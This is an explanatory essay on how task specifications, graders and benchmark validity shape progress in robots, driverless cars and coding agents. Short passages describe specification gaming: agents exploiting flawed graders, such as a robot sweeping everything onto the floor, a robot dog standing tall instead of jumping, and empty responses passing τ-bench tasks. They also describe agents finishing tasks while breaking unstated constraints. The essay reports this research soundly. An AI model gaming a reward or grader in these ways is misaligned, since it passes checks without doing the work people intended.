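# Task specification and benchmark validity as limits on AI agent progress

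## Agents, tasks and benchmarks: the background

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in a physical or digital environment to reach a goal. Examples include robots, driverless cars and programs that repair software. Developers train agents on tasks and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Before a task can be used for either purpose, someone has to write a task specification, which states the starting conditions, the goal, the constraints and the test of success. Someone also has to supply a grader, the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A grader can be test code, a written rule, a person or another AI model.

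The effect of task specification and benchmark validity on the speed of agent progress is open to dispute. On one view, agents improve quickly where people can state a task exactly and check the result easily, and slowly elsewhere. On another, data, algorithms, hardware or computing power limit progress first, and better tests would only measure it more accurately.

### Three agents and their tasks

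*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from robotics, a model that controls the robot arms of the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes in images from several cameras, the current position of the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "clean up the kitchen". It outputs a short run of motor commands. The robot carries out some of these, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats.

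A driverless car runs the same kind of cycle, and its actions are steering, braking and accelerating. Its task has no natural end, because the car must keep avoiding errors for as long as it drives, among people who react to what it does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, accepts the mean time between failures as a measure for self-driving in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), its comparison of progress across fields.

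A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it through the task. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent receives a report of a problem in a real software project and edits the code to fix it. The grader is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether parts of the code behave as they should (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*). The agent succeeds if the edited code passes these tests.

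### From a purpose to performance in use

In all three fields, a designer turns someone's purpose into a specified task, an agent attempts it, and a grader judges the attempt. The verdicts on many attempts are combined into a benchmark score, which people use to predict performance in use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives GSM8K as an example. This benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are word problems from school mathematics, and an answer counts as right when it exactly matches the reference answer.

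Clearing a kitchen table, which roboticists use to train and test robots, shows how a task can be narrower than its purpose. Suppose the purpose is to have the table ready for a family to eat breakfast in ten minutes, with the leftovers saved and nothing broken. In Physical Intelligence's training data, the task is to put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a dish bin. This specification doesn't cover things that are neither, such as half a pizza or a child's drawing.

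Instructions can also leave out how the work should be done. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the robot arm should grip the handle, and that some standards, such as the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt, are hard to put into words. They therefore add pictures to the instruction showing how the scene should look a moment later. Office work has the same problem. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, an agent that handles a refund must also get confirmation beforehand and report afterwards, but these duties are in the business's policy, not in the task text.

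An attempt can succeed for the wrong reason. If every training example shows dishes going into the dish bin, a robot can clear the table by habit, whatever the instruction. Ai and colleagues checked for this by telling the robot to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. The company's earlier models did poorly, and π0.7 did much better. An ordinary table-clearing test would not have exposed the weakness, because the habit and the instruction would have led to the same movements.

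The next step is to score the attempt. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) scored table clearing by the number of objects the robot put in the right place. This rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it does not penalize a cracked plate or coffee spilled on the way to the bin.

Combining verdicts into a single score also loses information. Suppose robot A puts nine of ten objects in the right place at every table, while robot B clears nine of ten tables perfectly and does nothing at the tenth. If each object counts, both robots score 90%. If only fully cleared tables count, A scores zero and B still scores 90%. Figure, a Californian robotics company, used the stricter kind of rule when it tested its humanoid robot in people's homes in 2026. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas,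 hace la cama* (2026), the robot earned no partial credit, and a run counted as a failure if a human intervened for safety.

Even a strict score only measures how a robot performs in a trial, and daily use in a household demands more. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, which covers the same tests, lists what a robot in daily use would have to cope with, including children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. The robot would also have to finish its tasks nearly every time, whereas succeeding in a majority of runs is enough for an impressive test result.

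### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what it should, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues define task validity and outcome validity for agents in a checklist.

- *Task validity*: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is there to test. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the time, because some requests were impossible to grant and doing nothing counted as the correct response.
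- *Outcome validity*: the grader reports success if and only if the agent in fact did the task. In SWE-bench Verified a wrong repair can pass, because the unit tests miss the case in which it fails.
- *Construct validity*: the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. In ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, one right label among five guesses was enough, so that, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out, a model could call a miniature schnauzer a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan as well and still get full marks.
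- *Predictive validity*: the degree to which scores forecast performance on work outside the benchmark. A driverless car's speed on a closed track, to take an example from Müller (2019), in *Measuring progress in robotics*, is no guide to how it will perform once there is traffic.

A benchmark's makers can check task and outcome validity by inspecting the task and the grader. Construct and predictive validity depend on what people conclude from the score, so inspection alone cannot establish them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predictive validity, or whether a score predicts performance in real deployment, as one kind of evidence for construct validity, or whether the test measures the right thing. Such evidence is scarce. For tests of common sense, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the relationship between scores and practical usefulness as relatively unmapped.

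Freiesleben and Zezulka put the reasoning from a score to a conclusion into a formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for a conclusion drawn from them, and $A$ for the assumptions that conclusion requires. The modest conclusion that a model will do about as well on new examples of the same kind requires only that the test examples are independent of the model, that they are a random sample from one population, and that there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data, breaks the first of these assumptions. The broader conclusion that a model is good at recognising images in general also requires that the results hold on other collections of images and under other scoring rules, and that there are grounds for thinking the chosen task represents image recognition.

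### Two senses of "limit"

Tasks and tests can limit what developers train and select systems for. In much of the work on agents, the agent makes many attempts, a grader marks each one, and the marks determine what the next version looks like. A task can't be used this way until somebody writes a grader for it, which is slow and expensive, as *Veritas* explains. If the grader has a flaw, this process trains the agent to exploit it. A robot trained only to leave the table empty might learn to sweep everything onto the floor. Wei's "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how well people can verify the result, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The proportionality is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measured relation.

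The other sense concerns what people know about how good systems are. METR measures software agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a day's work, because the figure is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what an experienced professional does in a normal day. Such misreadings matter because, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), scores influence which systems people adopt, what researchers work on and how the public thinks about progress.

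Correcting a grader inside a training loop changes the next agent, whereas correcting a test that only informs people leaves the agent as it was. In practice the two are hard to separate, since researchers use scores to decide what to improve. Müller recalls asking a senior figure in speech recognition in 2012 what advantage that field had. The answer was its shared benchmarks, which had been extremely useful but had also stifled progress, because people designed their systems for the test and ignored gestures and facial expressions, which it left out. This is one remark at one workshop, but a similar pattern now appears in programming on a larger scale. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds that systems are strong and improving fast on work that can be checked mechanically, such as by running a test suite. Benchmarks cover exactly that part of the work, so their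 scores climb steeply and overstate how well the same systems do the rest.

### The rival view, and how to test it

Much progress has come without any change to the tests. In an unusually clean comparison, Figure's household trials tested two versions of its control model that had the same architecture and the same data for the tasks. One started from random settings and the other from earlier training on a large collection of human behaviour. In 30 homes from which Figure had gathered no data, the first completed 9% of its runs and the second 56%, as Infobae reports. Kareer and colleagues got a similar result by adding recordings of people at work to a robot's training. The table-clearing score rose from 53 to 63, and success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%. In both cases the robots improved because they had more training data, while the tests stayed the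 same.

Other shortages have little to do with testing either. The OSWorld paper, which presents a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which a clearer statement of the goal would not have prevented. METR suggests that this finding may be a sign of poor tools.

A flawed benchmark may still rank models correctly, which gives the rival view a good answer to complaints about benchmark flaws. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set with new pictures, models scored about 11% to 14% worse than before, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka gather several further studies in which scores dropped on other image collections but the order of models largely held. ImageNet was therefore a fairly good guide to which model was better, which is most of what engineers need when choosing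 between methods, even though it was a poor guide to how well a model would do elsewhere.

Figure could make its comparison only because it had fixed the rules of the test in advance: for instance, the four corners of a towel had to come together to within an inch, and the robot had three minutes per towel. The result shows that data was short once a usable test existed, but not what happens without one. Data and specification are also less separate than the dispute suggests. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on recordings of mixed quality, including failures, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. The extra data helped because it was well labelled. Performance fell when Ai and colleagues left out the labels, and it also fell when they kept the labels but left out the recordings of robots' earlier evaluation runs.

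A fair test of the two views would change one thing at a time and measure performance in use, since a benchmark's own scores can't establish that it is valid. If more data or computing power brings large gains while the task and the grader stay fixed, that supports the rival view. If a more precise specification or a repaired grader brings large gains while data, model and computing power stay fixed, then the task or the test was limiting training. To find out whether a faulty benchmark misled people about which systems were better, researchers would need to correct it and run the same systems again. If the scores fall but the systems keep their order, as on ImageNet, people could still use the old version to identify better systems, whereas a change in the order would mean it had misled them.

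Comparing the speed of progress in different fields gives much weaker evidence. METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons in programming, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months, against roughly 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Code and mathematical answers are easy to check automatically, so the pattern fits Wei's law. But it fits the rival view equally well, because a coding agent needs no vehicle and can practise far more cheaply than a car can. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, in which case the slowest fields never enter the comparison.

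## What a task specification contains

Two people who share a home can understand "tidy the living room" well enough, but before developers can train a robot to do it or judge the result, someone has to fill in what the speaker left out. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large pretrained models, defines task specification in robotics as turning a person's description into a number that measures completion and progress. To compute that number, the designer must decide which objects belong where, what the robot may do while tidying, and who judges the outcome.

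| Part | "Tidy the living room", written out |
|---|---|
| Starting states and operating domain | Any furnished living room on one floor, with up to 40 loose objects and no pets or small children present |
| Goal | Toys in the toy box, books on the shelf, crockery in the kitchen, blankets folded on the sofa |
| Constraints | Break nothing, throw nothing away, open no bags or drawers, leave the half-finished jigsaw alone |
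| Success test | A resident inspects the room and finds at most two objects out of place and nothing damaged or missing |
| Time and cost limits | 30 minutes and one battery charge |
| Permitted human help | The robot may ask two questions; nobody may steer it or move objects for it |

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, which for a driverless car means certain streets, speeds and weather. The last two rows can decide whether a robot passes. For example, a robot that needs a remote operator for every tenth object passes or fails depending on the rule about human help.

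The four spoken words give the room and a rough goal. The speaker leaves out the rest because another adult would know it or could see it. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* points out that a room's present state already reflects what its residents want, so most changes would be unwelcome and doing nothing is often a good default. A tidying robot can't rely on that default because its job is to change the room, so it has to work out which parts of the mess are deliberate.

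The success test is often the hardest part to write. *Robotic Tasks and How to Specify Them?* (2024), the programme of a robotics workshop, asks how a robot butler would know that it had made a cup of coffee, whether by comparing it with a picture, tasting it or asking someone. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) score progress automatically in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, but concede that their method fails on chores such as "clean up all the laundry", where a person has to judge.

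Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave out of instructions. Fifty participants watched demonstrations of 15 tasks and wrote the instruction they would give another person. For tasks with a single movement, the instructions averaged 9.1 words and covered 95% of the actions, objects and destinations. For tasks with three or more movements, they averaged 15.8 words and covered 74%. The share of instructions that a listener could understand without looking at the scene fell from 89% to 27%. Xu and Wu counted only omissions from the goal, not missing constraints, time limits or success tests, so the true gap is wider.

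### Six channels

A designer can pass a task to a system in several ways, and each pins down a different part of it.

A *reward function* is a formula that scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to raise its score. The formula defines exactly what counts as better but not how to achieve it, and anything without a term in the formula doesn't affect the score. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents trained this way can outperform any expert because the designer only needs to be able to rate solutions, not find one. Designing the formula takes engineering time because first attempts often go wrong.

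For coding agents, a *test suite* also specifies the goal and constraints. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the goal is to make certain failing tests pass, and the constraint is to keep other tests passing. Tests are easy to run but take a lot of work to write. They don't cover every requirement, such as whether the next programmer can read the code, and in some SWE-bench problems they require details that the written task omits.

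*Demonstrations* show at least one acceptable way of doing the job, including habits that nobody could put into words. They don't show which features of the example matter. If every demonstration puts the books on the left-hand shelf, the rule could be "left" or "the shelf with space". *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* tests for this by taking all demonstrations of a task from one starting layout and then changing the layout. One remedy, which MIT News describes for a robot that learns to set a table, is to keep a probability distribution over the possible rules. The designer then chooses how cautiously the robot should act on that distribution. Demonstrations also take effort, since someone has to perform each one.

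A *goal image* shows the desired end state. It can specify both too much and too little. A photograph of a tidy room fixes the angle of every cushion but doesn't show that the vase must not be broken during the tidying. RoboCat, a robot model that is given its tasks as goal images, still needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to adapt to a new task. *RoboCat* (2023) suggests that images are better for specifying some tests of skill and language is better for others.

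Language is the easiest way for a user to specify a task, but usually the least complete. Much of the work is done earlier, by whoever collects the training data. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) notes that words and goal images carry more information about a task than a single reward number, but that developers need extra data, such as text descriptions of tasks, before a system can use them.

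With *human preference*, people compare attempts and say which they prefer, and a model trained to predict their choices provides the reward. This captures standards that people recognise but can't write down. However, it doesn't record the reasons for their choices, it misses faults the judges can't see, and it takes many hours of human attention.

### A literal reward

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a reasonable reward that fails to produce the intended behavior. The task is to get a robot dog's torso as high as possible, which requires a jump, and the obvious reward is torso height. Training on that reward always produced a robot that stood as tall as it could and never jumped. To jump, the robot must first crouch, and crouching lowers its score. A better reward must also encourage the crouch, so the designer needs to know something about jumping.

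In that example, a jump would have earned more reward than standing, but with other rewards the unwanted behaviour earns the highest score. A robot rewarded for an empty table, for instance, may sweep everything onto the floor, and more training would only make it better at doing so.

### Agrawal's argument

In *The Task Specification Problem* (2022), MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal argues that the difficulty of specifying tasks holds back general-purpose robots. Agrawal observes that existing robots, such as those that work in factories or vacuum floors, are impressive but very narrow. A robot butler would have to work from raw sensor readings and cope with situations it had never met. After reviewing the main ideas for teaching robots many tasks, Agrawal concludes that the main difficulty is getting what people know into the robot, and that algorithms and hardware are lesser obstacles.

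Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, spell out a version of the reasoning for robots that learn by trial and error:

1. A general robot needs a great deal of experience. Robots at work could collect it, but nobody deploys robots that aren't yet useful.
2. People can steer robots by remote control to produce demonstrations, but the human effort grows in proportion to the data.
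3. Trial and error in simulation escapes that limit. One standard algorithm, PPO, has already trained walking robots, dexterous hands and racing drones.
4. Each of those successes depended on engineers who adjusted the training environment by hand for that task. They chose the reward, the starting positions, what the robot could sense and what its commands controlled.
5. So this manual work, which the paper calls environment shaping, is the main bottleneck.

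Their evidence for the fourth step comes from undoing the adjustments one at a time. A simulated humanoid scored 7,554 with all of them in place. It scored 5,237 with a sparse reward, which gives little guidance along the way, and 67 when it had to command its motors directly. For a robot hand, a sparse reward alone cut the score from 38,777 to zero.

These effects are large, but most of the engineers' adjustments help the robots learn the task rather than specify it in the ordinary sense. Park and colleagues test every robot in an environment without the adjustments, where the task stays the same throughout. The remedy they propose, software that does the shaping automatically, would itself be an advance in algorithms.

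Robot models that take instructions in ordinary language are a harder test of the argument. Developers train these models on large collections of images and text and then on robot data, partly so that users can say what they want. If stating the task were the main obstacle, the models should succeed in most runs when given a complete instruction. Xu and Wu tested π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on Yang and colleagues' 120 simulated tasks. The robot succeeded in 38.0% of runs when the instruction named every action, object and destination, 33.5% when it described only the desired result, and 22.8% when it gave only the underlying wish, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour. Yang and colleagues found a similar drop, from 28.0% with their default wording to 15.3% with vague wording.

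Wording therefore matters, but 62% of runs failed even when the instructions were fully specified. Some of those failures came from how the model received its commands. On tasks with several steps, a related model, π0-FAST, improved from 8.2% to 19.5% when Xu and Wu issued the same commands one at a time. Returning the arm to its usual starting position between commands added another 11.8 points for π0.5. Neither change gave the robot new information about the task, so the weakness lay in execution.

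Whether this refutes Agrawal depends on what "transfer" covers. If it means telling a robot what to do, the results count against the claim, at least for these models on these simulated tasks. If it also includes demonstrations and environment shaping, then clumsy execution is a failure of transfer too, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim. Figure's household trials, where earlier training on human behaviour produced a large gain, fit the broad reading and the rival view equally well.

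Agrawal's own emphasis has shifted toward physical skill. In the summary of a talk, *Pathway to Robot Intelligence*, Agrawal (2024) observed that robots could already turn complex commands into steps, but that reliable physical skill was still hard to achieve. In *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal* (Woods, 2025), he called human-level use of the hands the biggest challenge and looked to algorithms and touch-sensitive hardware for progress. Other roboticists had long pointed to the same obstacle or a related one. Chelsea Finn told a podcast by the AI company Imbue (2022) that low-level motor control was a huge bottleneck and that language wouldn't help with it, and Ken Goldberg stresses perception in *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*. Specification remains a problem, though, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (November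 2026) describes the challenge as preserving a task's meaning from the request through the robot's decisions to its physical actions.

### Removing part of the instructions

Language agents allow a cleaner experiment because physical clumsiness doesn't affect the results. Researchers can take a task that an agent completes reliably, delete part of the instructions and observe the effect.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete ones, and 78% when it could question a simulated user who knew the missing facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 100% of the original tasks, 42% of the incomplete ones, and 74% when it could ask questions.

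The 53-point drop is partly due to the study's design. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the agents could do, then filled half of the MCP-Atlas set with versions that agents had consistently failed in trial runs. The drop therefore does not estimate how often vague requests fail in daily use. The incomplete recovery is more informative, because the answers were available to any agent that asked the right question.

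In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of missing information. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were ambiguous or absent. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The grader always applied the complete specification, and a run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to the constraints.

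| Instructions | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers to the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The scores in the second row understate how well the agents behaved, because nobody answered their questions during the runs and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask scored zero. The last column corrects for this by assuming that an agent whose question was answered would have done as well as it did with complete instructions.

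Missing constraints are more worrying because a user who forgot to mention a rule would receive a finished job with no sign that anything was wrong. Agents finished the task as often as before, but none of the 2,880 runs both finished it and kept to the rules. Some of the rules were hard to guess, so blaming the agents for every violation would be harsh.

Agents vary widely in how often they notice a gap. Huang and colleagues found that agents given the incomplete versions asked questions in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Pu and colleagues gave their agents a dedicated tool for asking, and GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs. On the software repairs of SWE-Bench Pro, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed to notice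 a gap in a shortened task and put an object in the wrong box in a simulated environment, without asking for the missing sorting rule.

Agents may find a vague phrase harder to notice than missing information. Pu and colleagues observed that wording such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the information completely could prompt them to ask a question. Huang and colleagues' estimates suggest a similar pattern for goals. Agents did better with an ambiguous goal than with no goal (25.0% against 12.5%), but if their questions had been answered, they would have done better with no goal (36.6% against 31.6%).

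When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained less from the answers. But asking more questions does not always help. In software repair, *Asking What Matters* (2026), which draws on 700 underspecified tasks, finds that performance often levels off or falls as the number of questions rises. Its simulated users were meant to reflect what typical users know, and a person who reports a bug may not know which function is at fault.

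### Do stronger models make precision unnecessary?

There is some evidence that better models will manage with vague instructions, as people do. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of tasks when the missing information was background knowledge, such as the meaning of jargon, but 37% when it was a threshold or similar requirement. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of software repair tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 96% of the originals. Asking questions did not improve its result, presumably because the code contained many of the answers. Robots show a milder version of the same ability, since π0.5 lost only 4.5 points when it had to work out the action from the desired result.

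However, models that do well with complete instructions don't reliably do well with incomplete ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the two OpenAI models ranked first and second of five with complete instructions, but fourth and fifth on average when something was missing. DeepSeek's larger model came last with complete instructions and first when the goal was missing. Neither experiment included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better at guessing what is missing.

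However capable an agent is, it can only use information it has access to. A robot can learn from the room, or from people in general, that books belong on shelves, but not that this family wants tonight's jigsaw left out and last week's put away. The agent has to ask about private facts like these, or someone has to tell it.

As models get better at inferring intent, users can say less. But developers who train or test that ability still have to know what the user meant and write it into a grader. Huang and colleagues could measure how agents handled missing constraints only because they had first written out every constraint.

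## How a checkable task speeds progress

Writing a task and building a grader take work, but many people can then reuse both with little effort. Researchers have long used shared tasks and scores to compare their ideas. More recently, developers have also trained models directly on a grader's results.

### The common task method

In the common task method, an organiser publishes a problem, gives every group the same training data and scores all entries automatically on the same test data. A group with a new idea can quickly find out whether it beats the best existing system. Other groups can then copy a successful idea, and a group loses little by trying one that fails.

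DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, made this the norm in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that it shifted attention from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete learning problems. Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters.

Speech researchers especially needed convincing scores. In the 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, argued that speech recognition and machine translation lacked scientific foundations and that engineering work on them was a waste of money. Liberman wrote in a 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek that Pierce's interventions halted most American research in both fields. A shared score let funders see progress without first settling whether Pierce was right.

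Speech recognition improved enormously in the following decades, but the common task method doesn't account for all of that improvement. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM's speech group was already at work in 1971. The computation a researcher could buy for a given sum also doubled every 12 to 18 months, which made far more complex methods practical. There was no comparable field without shared tests against which to measure the method's effect.

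The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. It also became a worse guide over time. By 2021, systems had been beating people on the two most studied benchmarks for several years, but people still understood speech better in most settings, according to *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021).

### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest provides better evidence because its training data stayed much the same. From 2010 to 2017, groups competed to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training their systems on about 1.2 million labelled examples. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. According to the same paper, the organisers changed some categories in the first two years but nothing after 2012,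 so a larger contest dataset can't explain the fall. By 2017 the error was 2.25%, against about 5% for a trained person, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

The largest single step in the ImageNet contest came in 2012, from a method that most researchers had neglected. Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet, the only one entered in 2012, beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points, and by 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Such networks already existed, but the contest gave sceptics a result they couldn't easily dismiss, because every group had used the same pictures and been scored by the same rule.

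It is hard to say whether ImageNet's contest or its data mattered more. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, holds that a standard competition drives progress and that a big labelled dataset alone does not. The essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* gives more weight to the data, which made much stronger algorithms possible. ImageNet supplied both the images needed to train AlexNet and the contest needed to persuade people that it worked.

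### The DARPA Grand Challenges

In its Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles, DARPA supplied a task, a test and a prize, but no large training set. A vehicle had to cross a desert course in under ten hours without human help. The figures below come from a report to Congress (DARPA, 2006) and an anniversary account (DARPA, 2014).

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
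| Vehicles that started | 15 | 23 |
| Farthest distance | 7.5 miles | 132 miles |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5, of which 4 within ten hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 |
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |

The improvement went beyond the winners. In 2005, 21 of the 23 vehicles drove at least 8 miles, farther than any vehicle had driven in 2004. Rehearsing was also hard, because DARPA closed the area more than two months beforehand and revealed the exact route two hours before the start.

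DARPA used smaller tests to help choose the finalists. Its staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a standard course of about 200 metres, then ran 43 vehicles on a longer course at a speedway. Results at both stages correlated well with performance in the desert race. Evidence that results on a small test predict results on a larger one is rare in AI, although the larger test here was still a race and not a working supply convoy.

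Nineteen months is too short for general advances in computing to explain much of the change. But DARPA had doubled the prize, 89 more teams had applied, and 35 teams came back with experience from 2004. Teams had to publish technical papers, so they could learn from one another. The new route had less climbing but more bends and narrower roads. The races show that a public task with a clear finish line can attract and focus a lot of effort, but not how much of that effort came from the clarity of the task rather than the money and publicity. DARPA concedes that the races' effect on driverless technology isn't easy to quantify.

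All three histories are also success stories. A fair estimate of how much shared tasks speed progress would have to include contests that produced none, which people are more likely to forget.

### Training on the grader's verdicts

In a contest, people read the scores and decide what to try next. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program uses the scores to adjust the model directly. A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check of the result. The process runs as follows:

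1. A developer supplies a task and a grader, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a faulty program with a test suite.
2. The model makes several attempts. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The grader marks each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training program changes the model's parameters so that the choices made in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.
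5. The changed model attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

For mathematics, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the reward as

$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the model's attempt, $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ its final answer and $a(x)$ the reference answer. The reward is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

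The same method works wherever a program can check the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games.

Agents that operate a computer need more preparation because the task has a starting state as well as an answer. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a minimum condition for their graders:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

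The grader $R$ must fail the untouched starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$ and pass a finished reference state $\mathcal{E}^*$. This rules out rewards for doing nothing, like those in τ-bench's airline tasks. But a grader can meet both requirements and still not match the instruction, so UI-Mate adds a separate automated stage that stress-tests and repairs the graders.

### Why a task needs some passes

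A perfect grader is useless for training if the model always fails. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the training program compares each score with the average of the eight. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.5, so each pass counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5, and training encourages the attempts that passed. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

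| Chance that one attempt passes | Share of eight-attempt groups with both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

With a pass rate of 0.1%, more than 99 groups in 100 are wasted. More attempts help, but slowly. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance of at least one pass in $k$ attempts is about $1 - e^{-pk}$, a formula that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses for repeated sampling. At 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one pass. That may be practical for a short program, but hardly for a real robot if someone has to reset the room after every attempt.

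This arithmetic probably helps explain why the score of Park and colleagues' simulated robot hand fell to zero when it received only a sparse reward. Developers can avoid this problem by starting with easier tasks, giving partial credit or using a model that already succeeds sometimes.

### Wei's law and Yao's "second half"

This kind of training is the basis of Wei's verifier's law, the claim that a task's ease of training is proportional to its ease of verification. Wei gives five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller hexagons of equal size meets all five, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests solutions, works on such problems. Inventing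 a diet meets almost none, because someone can propose a diet in a minute but needs years to find out whether it is healthy.

The law matters more to people who write tasks because, as Wei points out, preparation can make a task easier to verify. Reading code to see if it works is tedious, but anyone with a thorough set of tests can check a program in seconds. On this view, writing a good grader makes a task easier to train on, even though the task is no easier to do.

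Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The five conditions also omit the model's starting ability, which determines whether it has any successful attempts to learn from.

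In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a colleague of Wei's, argues that in the first half of AI's history, methods were harder to invent than tasks and earned more recognition. The paper that introduced ImageNet, a benchmark, has less than a third as many citations as the paper that introduced AlexNet, a model tested on it. But researchers now have a general recipe that combines pretraining on huge amounts of text, reasoning in words and reinforcement learning. In Yao's illustration, a method designed for one task might improve the score by 5%, while the next general model improves it by 30% without aiming at that task. The same recipe soon solves new, harder benchmarks too. Yao concludes that choosing what to train for, and how to measure it, now matters more than inventing training methods.

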